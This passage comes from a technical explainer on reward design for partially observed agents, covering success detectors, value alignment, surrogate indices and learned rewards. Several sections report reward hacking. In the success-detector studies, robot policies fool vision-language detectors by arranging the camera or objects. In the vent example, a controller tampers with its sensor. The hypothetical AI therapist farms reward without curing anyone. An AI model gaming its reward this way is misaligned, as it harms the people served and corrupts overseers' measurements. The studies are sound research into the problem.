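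Skogestad also requires the variable to respond strongly to the controls, because a constant best value alone doesn't make it useful. For example, the three fractions in a three-component mixture always add up to one, whatever the disturbance or the controller's actions, so holding their sum at one achieves nothing. The variable must also be easy to measure accurately, and if there are several variables, they should not be closely correlated.

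Skogestad compares four candidates in a distillation column that separates propylene from propane. Propylene, the lighter component, leaves at the top as *distillate*, the more valuable product, and the rest leaves at the bottom. The column condenses the vapour at the top and returns part of the liquid, called *reflux*, to improve the separation. One controller already keeps the distillate at its required purity, and the engineer must choose one more variable to hold constant. The table gives the loss in dollars per minute when propylene's share of the feed rises from 65% to 75%, and when the controller misses its target by 20%.

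| Variable held constant | Richer feed | 20% control error |
|---|---|---|
| Light component left in the bottom product | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| Reflux divided by feed | 0.006 | 0.119 |
| Reflux divided by distillate | 0.129 | 0.130 |
| Distillate divided by feed | 2.530 | Cannot operate |

The variable in the last row looks reasonable but performs badly. The controller draws off 63.9% of the feed as distillate, which suits a feed that is 65% light component. When the feed becomes richer in that component, the controller keeps the same ratio, so the extra leaves with the cheaper product. The plant loses money even though the controller's reading stays exactly on target. Controlling the ratio of reflux to feed works much better and needs only flow measurements, although it is more sensitive to control errors than controlling the composition of the bottom product.

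Self-optimising control has since spread to processes including wastewater treatment, grain drying and fuel cells. But Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Controlled Variables Based Dynamic Self-Optimizing Control* that it mostly applies to plants that settle into a steady state, with disturbances that last much longer than the plant takes to respond. A plant that makes products in batches, or often switches between grades, may never settle. For such plants, the researchers train a neural network that takes the observations and a proposed action as inputs. The controller chooses an action for which the network's output is zero. Several actions can meet this condition for the same observations, so the method can represent cases with more than one good response. Most of the heavy calculation still happens before the plant runs.

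### Training with the simulator's state

A designer who has no formula for how a robot should behave can train the robot in a simulator that tracks every object. The simulator can compute the reward for opening a drawer from the drawer's exact position, while the policy receives only camera images. A laboratory can do the same with a real drawer by attaching a position sensor, which the robot's future owner will not have.

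Some quantities, such as the shape of a rope, are difficult to reduce to a few numbers even in a laboratory. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) rewarded a robot only when its camera image exactly matched an image of the goal. An exact match almost never happens by chance, so they relabelled past attempts as if the image the robot reached had been its goal. The method performed about as well as training with rewards calculated from the true state. Such a reward can't distinguish outcomes that look the same, such as a scrubbed floor and one whose dirt has been covered.

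Designers can also give the simulator's state to a critic during training. The critic predicts the return, and the difference between the predicted and actual return indicates whether an action taken by the policy, or *actor*, turned out better than expected.

Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, trace the benefit to *aliasing*, where different situations look the same to the agent. Suppose a warehouse robot sees the same closed door whether the aisle behind it is clear or blocked. A critic that sees only the door must predict one average return for both cases, so it rates the robot's actions too high when the aisle is clear and too low when it is blocked. Seeing the aisle as well would let the critic predict a separate return for each case. Lambrechts and colleagues prove a bound on the learning error in which the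 terms caused by aliasing disappear when the critic sees the state. Their proof covers critics that are linear functions of fixed features.

A critic given only the state can estimate the robot's prospects wrongly, because the robot's next action also depends on its memory. For example, two robots in the same place have different prospects if only one remembers that an aisle is blocked. Earlier work showed that leaving the robot's history out of the critic's input can bias the gradient, and that adding it removes the bias. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) shows that designers can also use less than the full state. In their framework, any extra signal that depends on the state leaves the gradient unbiased, and in their experiments well-chosen signals matched or beat full-state critics. A laboratory with one extra instrument can therefore give its readings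 to the critic without reconstructing the rest of the state.

*Teacher-student distillation* uses the same information in two stages. The designer trains a teacher policy that receives the full state, then trains a student with ordinary sensors to copy the teacher's actions. This can work well if the student can infer the information the teacher used. It works badly when the student needs to gather information first. Suppose a parcel is behind one of two doors. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10, opening the wrong one gives −10, and looking through a window first gives −1. The teacher's input includes the parcel's location, so it never looks. A student that copies it opens each door half the time and gets 0 on average, whereas looking first would get 9. Reinforcement learning with a privileged critic can in principle find the better policy, because it scores the robot on the results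 of its own actions.

Training labels can also help an agent estimate its progress on a task. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider a robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot but cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. The robot receives its true rewards after each training episode. After training, it has only a detector, which might give a cell a 30% chance of containing gold. If the robot digs there ten times and treats each dig as an independent chance, it will be 97% sure that it has gold. The probability is still 30%, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does. The researchers therefore train a model to predict the stage of the task directly from the whole history, so that it can learn how the detector's errors are correlated.

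### Whether reward teaches the hidden state

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested whether an agent that receives true rewards in training learns to track whatever determines them. The experiments used finite automata, simple machines with a handful of states. Each symbol that an automaton receives moves it to a definite next state. In most of the experiments, the agent chose the symbol at about half the steps, and the rest were random. The agent saw every symbol but never the state, and received a reward of 1 if the automaton finished in an accepting state. In the "parity" task, for example, the sequence had to contain an even number of 1s. The symbols determine the state exactly, so an agent with a good enough memory has no uncertainty about it.

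Because Allchin knew each automaton, the best possible score could be calculated. In the parity task, a perfect player always wins if it controls the last symbol and wins half the time if it doesn't, for a success rate of 75%. Random play wins 50% of the time, or 0.67 of the optimum. Allchin also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict the automaton's state from the agent's internal activity. To check that the network had enough capacity, Allchin trained the same kind of recurrent network directly on the true states, and it learned them perfectly.

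With a weak training algorithm, the agent stayed at 0.67 on parity and the probe did no better than chance, even after five times the usual training. A stronger algorithm raised the score to about 0.80, but the probe still recovered only part of the state. Parity is hard to learn partly because a single random symbol makes odd and even equally likely. An agent that isn't yet tracking parity wins equally often with 0 or 1 as its last symbol, so the reward favours neither. Tracking parity would help only if the agent also used it to choose the last symbol. Allchin proposes a similar loss of credit for early actions as a possible mechanism, but doesn't claim that it fully explains the learning.

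Parity belongs to a class called *permutation automata*, in which no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. No symbol resets the machine, so an agent can never forget the past and start afresh. Allchin trained agents on 153 new automata and counted a failure when the probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state. Agents failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and on 20 of the 50 others. A designer can check for this property before training, but its absence does not guarantee success.

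The agents reached at least 0.85 of the best possible score in only 2 of the 106 cases where they failed to encode the state. By contrast, on a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, the probe could read much of the state, but the agents reached only 0.41 of the best possible score. Allchin calls this a *planning gap*, and calls a failure to encode the state a *perception gap*. A low score alone does not show which gap caused it.

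The designer can also use knowledge of the true state by training the network to predict it. On a task that required counting in a cycle of 11, ordinary training reached 0.46 of the optimum, and adding the prediction training raised this by 0.43. Better observations can help too. On a cycle of 5, an extra signal that revealed the state about one step in ten was enough for agents to reach 0.90.

These automata are tiny, with at most 11 states in the synthetic tasks. Allchin also extracted automata from existing software and records. One for barcode check digits had 20 states and was hard to learn, but agents learned all seven that came from logs of real processes, such as loan applications. None of those seven was a permutation automaton.

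### Success detectors

When a robot learns outside the simulator, it needs another source of reward. One option is a *success detector*, a model that judges from a recording whether the robot has completed the instructed task. Its developers train it on examples they have labelled, so that it can apply the same judgements in settings where nobody is labelling. *Vision-language models*, which take images and text as input, are now a common basis for detectors. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) traces the development of these detectors from models that classified a task as complete or incomplete, around 2023, to recent ones that also score partial progress.

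These detectors make basic mistakes, rewarding failed attempts and withholding reward from successful ones. *RoboReward* (2026) examines Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics. The model gave a robot full marks for putting a toy monkey on a towel, although the gripper was still holding the monkey in the air. It gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer successfully.

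A stricter threshold for success can reduce false positives but increase false negatives. In *VLAW* (2026), a detector that answered "yes" or "no" accepted too many failed runs. *VLAW* instead counted a run as successful only if the detector gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced the false positives. But a stricter rule cannot recover successes that the detector has missed, and the yes-or-no answers had already rejected 7 of 22 successful runs.

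Fine-tuning a model to detect robot failures doesn't necessarily help it on new robots and tasks. *FailBench* (2026) compares fine-tuned detectors with general vision-language models. Every fine-tuned detector scored below every general model except the smallest. Five of the detectors could be compared directly with the models they were fine-tuned from, and all five did worse. Training on labelled outcomes seems to have taught them something about the original data that did not transfer.

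A detector's accuracy on recorded runs is also a poor predictor of what happens when a policy optimises its score. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compares the success a detector reports with the success the robot achieves. With GPT-5 and Gemini models as detectors, many policies learned to get high scores while almost never completing the task. Some placed the camera or the objects so that the model confidently reported success, which is a form of tampering. The detector developed in *SOLE-R1* was more cautious, but its caution meant that it sometimes gave no credit for near misses that would have been useful steps towards success.

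Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that a policy can exploit a detector while its true success rate rises, which makes the exploit harder to notice than if the policy never succeeded. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They fine-tuned its policy on scores from Robometer, a reward model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of a run. For comparison, they repeated the training with another reward model, RoboReward-8B, and with the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of runs, and in another 14.1% it failed but opened the upper drawer further. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

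| Source of reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A developer who watched only the success rate would have been satisfied with Robometer. Its accuracy also looked good, because when given one successful and one failed run from the initial policy, it scored the successful run higher about 85% of the time. When the failed run was one with the wrong drawer, however, this fell to 54%, little better than chance. The overall figure was high because most failures made so little progress that they were easy to recognise.

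Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for optimisation that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each run is proportional to

old probability × exp(score / τ),

where a smaller τ means stronger optimisation. To see the effect, suppose that 20% of runs succeed, 10% open the wrong drawer and 70% achieve nothing, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. With τ = 0.5, the shares become about 47%, 19% and 33%. Wrong-drawer runs nearly double even though the detector scores them below successes, because both kinds replace runs that score far lower. With much stronger optimisation, successes would eventually crowd out the wrong-drawer runs, but only if the detector really did score successes higher.

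An outcome should become more common during training if it scores higher than the runs it can replace, and developers can test for this before training. Luo and colleagues used the test on a task in which a robot had to stack one cube and ignore another. They predicted which of three arrangements would make wrong-cube stacks more common. Training raised the share of these stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase it in the other two.

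To repair the reward, they re-rendered each recording with every object that the instruction did not mention back in its original place, then scored the new images with Robometer. Robometer no longer scored opening the upper drawer as progress. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. On a real robot arm, policies trained on the original scores opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 10.8% for policies trained on the repaired reward and 8.3% before fine-tuning. The repair requires no labels, but someone must be able to reconstruct the scene, which is easiest in a simulator that already stores the position of every object.

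### When the designer's model is wrong

A success detector is a model of the outcome, and the other methods rely on models too. An error in the model can mislead the designer about what to improve. Suppose the designer of the conveyor line has confused the two probabilities, so that the line really jams with probability 0.3 and clears with probability 0.1. Throughput is then 0.25 instead of 0.75, and the slopes swap magnitudes, becoming −0.625 for jamming and 1.875 for clearing. Increasing the clearing probability now raises throughput three times as much as reducing the jamming probability by the same amount, but a designer who follows the original gradient will prioritise preventing jams.

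One response is to design for several possible models at once. Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) describes *hidden-model* POMDPs, in which the true environment is one of a known set but the controller is not told which. The environments may differ in what actions do or which rewards they give. The rfPG algorithm searches for a controller with the highest possible worst-case score across the set. It repeatedly finds the environment where the current controller scores lowest and adjusts the controller along the gradient of its score there.

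The search uses similarities between the environments to avoid checking each one separately, and can cover more than a hundred thousand of them. In one test, a robot had to reach a goal without knowing where a rock lay in its path. The algorithm found a nearly optimal controller with only two memory states. In simulated tests, its controllers did better than several alternatives in environments that were not used for training. So far the method handles only discrete problems, while many real robots have continuous positions and speeds.

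Robustness can sacrifice a lot of expected performance if the designer's worst model is unlikely. Suppose the conveyor's designer can either lower the jam probability by 0.05 or raise the clearing probability by 0.05, but not both, and does not know which of the two models is true.

| Model | Fewer jams | Faster clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Jams 0.1, clears 0.3 | 0.857 | 0.778 |
| Jams 0.3, clears 0.1 | 0.286 | 0.333 |

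Both choices give their lowest throughput under the second model, so a robust designer chooses faster clearing, which does better there. Compared with preventing jams, this choice loses 0.079 parcels per step if the first model is true and gains only 0.047 if the second is. A designer who thinks the models equally likely would therefore do better on average by preventing jams. The robust choice also guarantees a minimum throughput only if one of the two models is true. If some jams never clear without a mechanic, which neither model allows for, throughput can fall well below the 0.333 that the designer took to be the worst case.

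## Turning a person's utility into a reward over what the agent senses

One general recipe turns the utilities of the heated room's owner into a reward for the controller. Let x be what the agent perceives, including its own actions, and let U be the person's utility for what really happened. The agent's reward for x is the person's expected utility given x:

r(x) = E[U | x].

This is the perceived reward, but here the designer works it out beforehand and gives the agent a table or formula, so the agent needs no concept of occupancy or comfort. It can be a simple trial-and-error learner that treats the numbers as an ordinary reward.

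A policy produces each perception x with probability Pr(x), so its expected reward is Σₓ Pr(x) E[U | x], which is also its expected utility. The policy with the highest expected reward therefore also has the highest expected utility for the person. This argument requires E[U | x] to be the same whichever policy produced x. If the agent can arrive at the same perception in two ways, one good for the person and one bad, no single reward for that perception is right for both.

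### Structural and functional alignment

Shapiro and Shachter (2002) were early to use the term "value alignment" for this problem, in *User-agent value alignment*. They start from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal delegates work to an agent with different values and has to provide suitable incentives. An employer can pay a salesperson commission because both know what a sale is. Shapiro and Shachter ask what happens when the principal and agent have no common description of the problem, as when the principal is a user and the agent is a device with a limited set of percepts and actions. For example, a device that senses only carbon dioxide can't use a reward defined in terms of the user's comfort.

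Shapiro and Gervasio, in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, summarise the solution, which has two parts. *Structural alignment* means that the agent can affect the person's utility only through features that its own reward also tracks. It is a conditional independence:

Pr(U | x, a) = Pr(U | x),

where x is now the set of features that the reward depends on and a is anything the agent might do. Someone who already knows x learns nothing more about how the person fared by hearing what the agent did.

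*Functional alignment* means that the agent always chooses the action the person would prefer. Structural alignment doesn't guarantee this, since a controller could track all the right features but have every sign reversed. Once the structure is in place, though, the designer can get functional alignment by adjusting the numbers to those the recipe gives.

Shapiro and Shachter prove that a designer can always create the necessary conditions, for any user and any device, and their proof shows how. If no smaller set of features is enough, x can include every action and observation. The actions then add nothing to x because it already contains them.

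The same choice of x also makes E[U | x] independent of the policy. The joint probability of a hidden state sequence and a record x is a product of two groups of factors. One group describes the world, including how the states change and what the sensors report. The other gives the probability that the policy takes each action after the observations before it. This second group depends only on x, because the agent can base its actions only on what x records, so it cancels when we divide by Pr(x). The probabilities of the hidden states given x are therefore the same for every policy.

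To set the rewards, the designer first gives the agent features that can stand in for some of the things the person cares about, such as a carbon dioxide reading for occupancy. Then, in a series of assessments, the designer asks the person to consider a situation x that the agent might perceive, together with the corresponding situation y in the person's own terms. The designer uses the expected utility of y as the reward for x.

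Shapiro and Gervasio call the result the "be all you can be" guarantee. An aligned agent will do everything it can to maximise the person's utility, and the designer knows this before the agent has learned anything about its environment. Such assurance is unusual for a learning system because it comes from checking the reward rather than watching the behaviour. It assumes that the agent learns to maximise its reward.

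The difficulty is the number of assessments. A controller with two possible readings and two actions needs four assessments for a single decision. If the owner's utility instead depends on the whole day, perhaps because a third cold hour is much worse than the first, then with one reading and one decision an hour there are 4²⁴ possible records to assess, or about 280 trillion. Good surrogate features reduce this number because they make most of the record irrelevant. Limiting what the agent may do also helps. In a simulation of freeway driving, a hand-written plan left Shapiro and Gervasio's agent with 24 combinations of situation and action, compared with more than 20,000 without it.

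A designer with a reliable model can avoid most of the assessments, because the owner states only the utilities of the real outcomes and the designer computes the expected utility for each record. The owner of the heated room has already stated four such utilities, and the installer's week of observation supplied the rest of the model.

### The heating controller solved

Since the room is occupied half the time and the sensor is right 80% of the time, a high reading means an 80% chance that someone is there and a low reading means a 20% chance. The rewards follow from these probabilities and the owner's utilities.

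| Reading and action | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| High, heat | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−6) | 6.8 |
| High, off | 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 | −8 |
| Low, heat | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−6) | −2.8 |
| Low, off | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 | −2 |

The controller should heat the room only when the reading is high. High and low readings each come up half the time, so this policy earns an average of (6.8 − 2)/2 = 2.4. Always heating earns 2.0, never heating earns −5, and heating only when the reading is low earns −5.4.

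A controller that could detect whether someone was in the room would earn 5, because it would heat the room exactly when someone was there. The guarantee does not close the 2.6 gap between that and what the aligned controller earns. An aligned controller makes the best use of its sensor, but this sensor adds only 0.4 to what the owner would get by leaving the heating on without a sensor.

Heating is worthwhile when the chance of occupancy is above 3/13, or about 23%, and a low reading puts it just below that, at 20%. Suppose the owner did the assessments from memory and thought the sensor was right only 70% of the time. The owner would then put the chance of occupancy after a low reading at 30%, and the resulting rewards would make the controller heat the room all the time. The owner would prefer this, given that belief, but would get 2.0 instead of 2.4. Functional alignment is alignment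 with the person's choices, which depend on what the person believes as well as what the person wants.

Rewards estimated from records can also be wrong because of how the recorded actions were chosen. Suppose the designer logs a month in which the occupants controlled the heating themselves, switching it on when they came in and off when they left. Every heated room in the log is occupied, so heating gets a reward of 10 after either reading. A controller trained on these rewards heats all the time and appears to earn 10 per decision, while the owner gets 2.0. The cancellation in the proof fails because the occupants acted on whether they were in the room, which isn't in x. The designer could avoid this by choosing the heating at random during the month, but some evenings would be cold.

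### A vent beside the sensor

The controller now gets one more action. Before it takes a reading, it can open a vent that blows stale air from a duct over the sensor. The reading is then always high, and the vent has no effect on the people in the room. The designer leaves the reward table unchanged.

The controller's best policy is now to open the vent, read "high" and heat the room, which earns it 6.8 every time. It heats the room whether or not anyone is there, so the owner's true utility falls from 2.4, its value before the controller had the vent, to 2.0, even though the controller's score has nearly tripled.

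The vent broke structural alignment because x no longer includes enough information about the owner's utility. A high reading means an 80% chance of occupancy when the vent is closed, but only the original 50% when it is open. Someone who knows the reading and the heating setting can therefore still learn something about the owner's utility by finding out whether the vent is open.

The fix is to include the vent in x and assess the two new situations. With the vent open, heating is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2.0 and leaving the heating off is worth −5. Opening the vent is now worth at most 2.0 and keeping it closed is worth 2.4, so the controller keeps it closed.

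The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. If the owner only ranked the six situations from 6 (best) to 1 (worst), then opening the vent and heating would score 5. Keeping the vent closed would score 6 on a high reading and 4 on a low one, which also averages 5, so the controller would have no reason to prefer either option.

Assessing the vent has an advantage over forbidding it if opening it sometimes helps. If opening the vent also freshened the air, and the owner valued that at 1, opening it and heating would be worth 3.0. The controller would then open the vent, as the owner would want. But this works only if someone notices that the action needs assessing. Using a full record of actions and observations as x leaves nothing out in principle, but it needs trillions of assessments.

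### Expected utility and regret

Kosoy accepts that the perceived reward preserves every policy's expected utility, but points out that it does not preserve regret, which seems to vanish in the unlearnable example.

The heating controller can show the same effect. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50% chance that the installer connected the sensor backwards, swapping "high" and "low". Each reading then leaves the chance of occupancy at 50%, so the reward is always 2.0 for heating and −5 for not heating. Always heating is the best policy and earns 2.0. The policy "heat when the reading is high" earns 2.4 if the wiring is right and −5.4 if it is wrong, which averages to −1.5. The perceived reward also gives −1.5, so the expected utilities agree.

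Once the wiring is fixed, a controller that knew how the installer had connected the sensor could earn 2.4, so the controller that always heats has a true regret of 0.4 per decision. Its regret in perceived reward is zero, since no policy scores above 2.0. Both wirings produce high readings half the time, so the controller will never learn from its readings which one it has. Looking into the room a few times would probably reveal the wiring, but the perceived reward doesn't show any gain from looking.

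A high perceived reward is therefore no evidence that the sensors are adequate. The designer has to decide separately which sensors to use, or whether to have somebody check, by comparing the controller's score with the score that better information would allow.

### Surrogates and the surrogate index

Medical researchers met the problem in another form. A trial of an AIDS drug can measure the amount of virus in patients' blood long before it can show who lives longer. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition under which the early measurement can stand in for the late outcome. Let A be the treatment, S the surrogates, X what the researchers knew about each patient beforehand and Y the long-term outcome. The condition is

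Pr(Y | S, X, A) = Pr(Y | S, X).

Once the researchers know S and X, also knowing the treatment does not help them predict Y any better. This condition has the same form as structural alignment, with the agent's action as the treatment, the features in its reward as the surrogates and the person's utility as the outcome. Unlike a drug, an agent that maximises a surrogate searches through all its actions for ways to raise it, so the condition has to hold for actions nobody has tried yet.

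Economists use the condition to combine two sets of data. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, describe a method by Susan Athey and colleagues for cases where an experiment ended before the long-term outcome and an older data set includes the outcome but not the treatment. The *surrogate index* is the expected outcome given the surrogates and the background variables:

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X].

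Researchers estimate μ from the older data, calculate it for everyone in the experiment, and compare its average in the treated and untreated groups. The index is the reward r(x) = E[U | x] in different notation.

Suppose that people who have a job a year after leaving a training scheme earn an average of $30,000 in their tenth year, and those who don't earn an average of $18,000. If a new scheme raises first-year employment from 50% to 60%, the index predicts that it will raise average tenth-year earnings by 0.1 × $12,000 = $1,200. Researchers can make this estimate without waiting ten years.

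The method also needs *comparability*, meaning that people with the same S and X have the same distribution of outcomes in both data sets. The heating controller needs it too. Suppose the room was occupied half the time during the installer's week but is now occupied 60% of the time. A low reading now means a 27% chance of occupancy, which is above the 23% threshold, so the controller should heat all the time. With the old rewards, it still leaves the heating off on a low reading and earns 3.12 instead of the 3.6 it would earn by heating all the time.

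#### How a surrogate can mislead

A surrogate can fail even if the treatment affects the outcome only by moving the surrogate. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a streaming service that uses viewing time to predict whether subscribers will stay. People with more free time watch more and are more likely to keep their subscriptions. Part of the link between viewing and staying therefore comes from free time, and the service will overestimate what it gains by getting people to watch more. In the training example, if ability accounts for $7,000 of the $12,000 gap, the scheme adds $500, not $1,200.

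In worse cases the prediction has the wrong sign. Suppose a change to the service adds two hours of viewing a week for the 80% of subscribers who hardly ever cancel. It takes half an hour away from the other 20%, and one in twenty of them cancels as a result. Average viewing rises by an hour and a half, but the service loses 1% of its subscribers. Statisticians call this a *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse.

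The same problem arises with the vent. Suppose the controller heats whenever the reading is high. With the vent closed, the owner's utility averages 6.8 when the reading is high and −2 when it is low, so high readings are associated with higher utility. Yet opening the vent raises the share of high readings from 50% to 100% and lowers the owner's average utility from 2.4 to 2.0, even though the vent affects the owner only through the reading. This happens because occupancy affects both the reading and the utility, just as free time affects both viewing and staying.

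*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) splits Prentice's condition into two restrictions. All of the treatment's effect on the outcome must pass through the surrogates, and no hidden factor may influence both the surrogates and the outcome. Measuring more surrogates makes the first restriction more plausible, but it doesn't remove a hidden common cause.

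A company that has run many experiments can use them to get round the hidden cause. It assigned people to each version of the service at random, so the assignment has nothing to do with their free time. If versions that raised average viewing also raised the share of people who stayed, free time cannot be the reason. The calculation looks for a function h of the surrogates whose average matches the average outcome in every past experiment:

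E[Y − h(S) | A] = 0.

In practice, each experiment has a limited number of participants, and most experiments have tiny effects. A group that happens to include people with more free time will have higher averages for both viewing and staying. This brings back the original bias, and adding more experiments of the same size doesn't remove it. Bibaut and his co-authors therefore split each group, taking the surrogates from some members and the outcome from the others, so that the chance errors are no longer related.

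The 2024 version allows h to have almost any shape. It still assumes that some h gives the right average for the new treatment. This holds, for example, if the surrogate and the hidden factor contribute to the outcome as separate terms in a sum. The heated room doesn't fit that pattern, because heating is good when the room is occupied and bad when it is empty.

Hung and Chen consider a company or agency without such a stock of experiments. They use two extra measurements that indirectly reflect the hidden factor. For a training scheme where the hidden factor is ability or motivation, the first could be a test taken before the scheme starts. Both data sets must include the test, and it must not affect who enters the scheme or who finds work except through what it reveals about ability. The second could be a later survey of how confident people are about looking for work. Only the older data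 set needs the survey, and its results must be unrelated to long-term earnings once the researchers account for employment, background and ability.

Neither measurement is accurate enough for researchers to correct for ability directly. But the two measurements reflect the same ability in different ways, so researchers can use one to allow for the errors in the other. They use both to construct one function that fills in the missing outcomes in the experiment and another that reweights the older data to resemble the experiment. Combining these functions keeps the estimate valid if some parts of the model are wrong.

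In a test on Job Corps, an American training programme, the new estimates closely matched the experimental results in cases where the ordinary surrogate index was biased. The method cannot handle a treatment that affects the outcome other than through the surrogates, because no data set includes both the treatment and the outcome, so the data can't reveal that effect. Similarly, a designer who lets an agent pursue a surrogate can't detect any harm that the surrogate doesn't register until somebody looks at the outcomes themselves.

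### When raters mix future value into reward

If the agent adds up rewards over many steps, the recipe also depends on people judging only what each step is worth in itself. People tend to include what they expect to happen later. For example, the owner may be pleased to find an empty room warm at five o'clock because the family gets home at six. A designer who records this as a reward for heating empty rooms counts the evening's comfort twice on most days, and rewards the controller even on days when nobody comes home.

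*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much damage this can do. In its opening example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream in front of an AI assistant. The assistant cannot tell from this choice alone whether vegetables are a means or an end for her. If she likes the taste, they are an end, and the assistant should cook more of them. If she dislikes the taste and chose them for her health, they are a means, and the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

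The paper writes r for the true reward of a state and V\* for its *value*, which is how much better than the long-run average the rewards from that state onwards will be if the agent acts as well as possible. A learned reward r̂ *conflates* the two if, apart from a change of scale and a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V\*,

for some β above 0 and up to 1. The number β is the degree of conflation, and at β = 1 the agent receives pure value as its reward.

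The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a "common" state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. When it succeeds, it reaches an "instrumental goal" with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the "terminal goal", which has a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The right policy is always to move on, which earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step.

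Suppose ε = 0.01 and M = 100, so that the right policy averages 0.97. Relative to the common state, the terminal goal has a value of about 99 and the instrumental goal about 97, since an agent at the instrumental goal is one step from the terminal goal. With β = 0.03, the learned reward is 0 for the common state, about 1.9 for the instrumental goal and about 100 for the terminal goal. The terminal goal's learned reward is still about fifty times the instrumental goal's, but an agent that keeps going round the circuit averages only 1.0 in learned reward, while one that stops at the instrumental goal gets 1.9 at every step. The agent therefore stops there for good, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average. With these values of ε and M, any β above about 0.02 has the same effect.

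Marklund and colleagues prove the general version for this environment. For any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, the best policy for the learned reward has the worst possible true average once M is large enough and ε is small enough. They trace the problem to the environment's structure, in which states with high rewards are hard to revisit and the agent can stay indefinitely in some states with high value but poor rewards.

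The usual method of learning rewards from people's choices can produce this error in full. Developers show a person two short clips of behaviour and assume that the probability of choosing one over the other depends on the difference between their total rewards. Suppose people also add the value of the state in which each clip ends. If both clips show a single move from the same starting state, the starting reward cancels, and the choice depends only on the values of the states the moves lead to. The standard model has no term for value, so it treats the difference as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value, and even 2% value can be too much.

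Something similar has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and others in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with compulsive habits. Human therapists ask a patient to resist the compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward learned from their transcripts would probably give credit for the one-minute exercise. Because a cured patient stops coming, the program might get the most reward by repeating that exercise and never curing anyone.

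The proof covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will rarely fit their exact definition of conflation. The ladder suggests the mechanism can operate without an exact fit. How often the mechanism matters in larger systems is an open question.

Rewarding progress can be useful, and designers do it deliberately to speed up learning. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues found a way to do it that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In its simplest form, the agent gains reward equal to the increase in value when it moves to a better state, and loses the same amount when it moves back. The agent is therefore rewarded once for climbing the ladder and receives nothing more for standing on the top rung.

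People sometimes give roughly this kind of feedback, judging an action against the best one available. A reward that measured this exactly would be safe, because the best action would score 0 and every other action would score less. But Bradley Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that agents did poorly in a set of test environments when the learned reward only approximated this comparison.

Another remedy is to add the missing term to the model of how people choose. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Given two clips that both end before the robot reaches the treasure, most people would prefer the one where it gets closer, but the standard model predicts that they will be indifferent. The alternative model scores each clip by its total reward plus V(s), the value of its last state s, and learns both the reward r and V from people's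 choices. The agent then optimises r alone. This should work to the extent that people choose that way, though Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate means from ends perfectly.

Van Roy adds that the person, like Shapiro and Shachter's users, may keep track of the situation differently from the agent and attach rewards to states that the agent's model does not contain. The learner then has to work out what the person's states are as well as how much the person values them.

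## Learning when the reward is shown only sometimes or at a cost

To write a reward in advance, someone has to assess every situation the agent might meet. If a person or an instrument instead scores the agent's behaviour as it happens, only the situations that arise need assessing, but each score still takes effort. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial, where the reward is the patient's outcome and measuring it takes an expensive test. In such a setting, the agent earns a reward at every step but sees only some of these rewards.

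### Paying for each look

In a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, an agent chooses again and again between K options, or *arms*. Each arm pays a random reward with a fixed average that the agent doesn't know. In the ordinary version the agent sees every reward. In *active reinforcement learning* it sees a reward only if it pays a cost c. If μ\* is the average of the best arm, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 when the agent looks and 0 when it doesn't, the regret over n rounds is

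E[ Σₜ (μ\* − Rₜ + c Qₜ) ].

Unseen rewards count in this sum exactly as much as seen ones.

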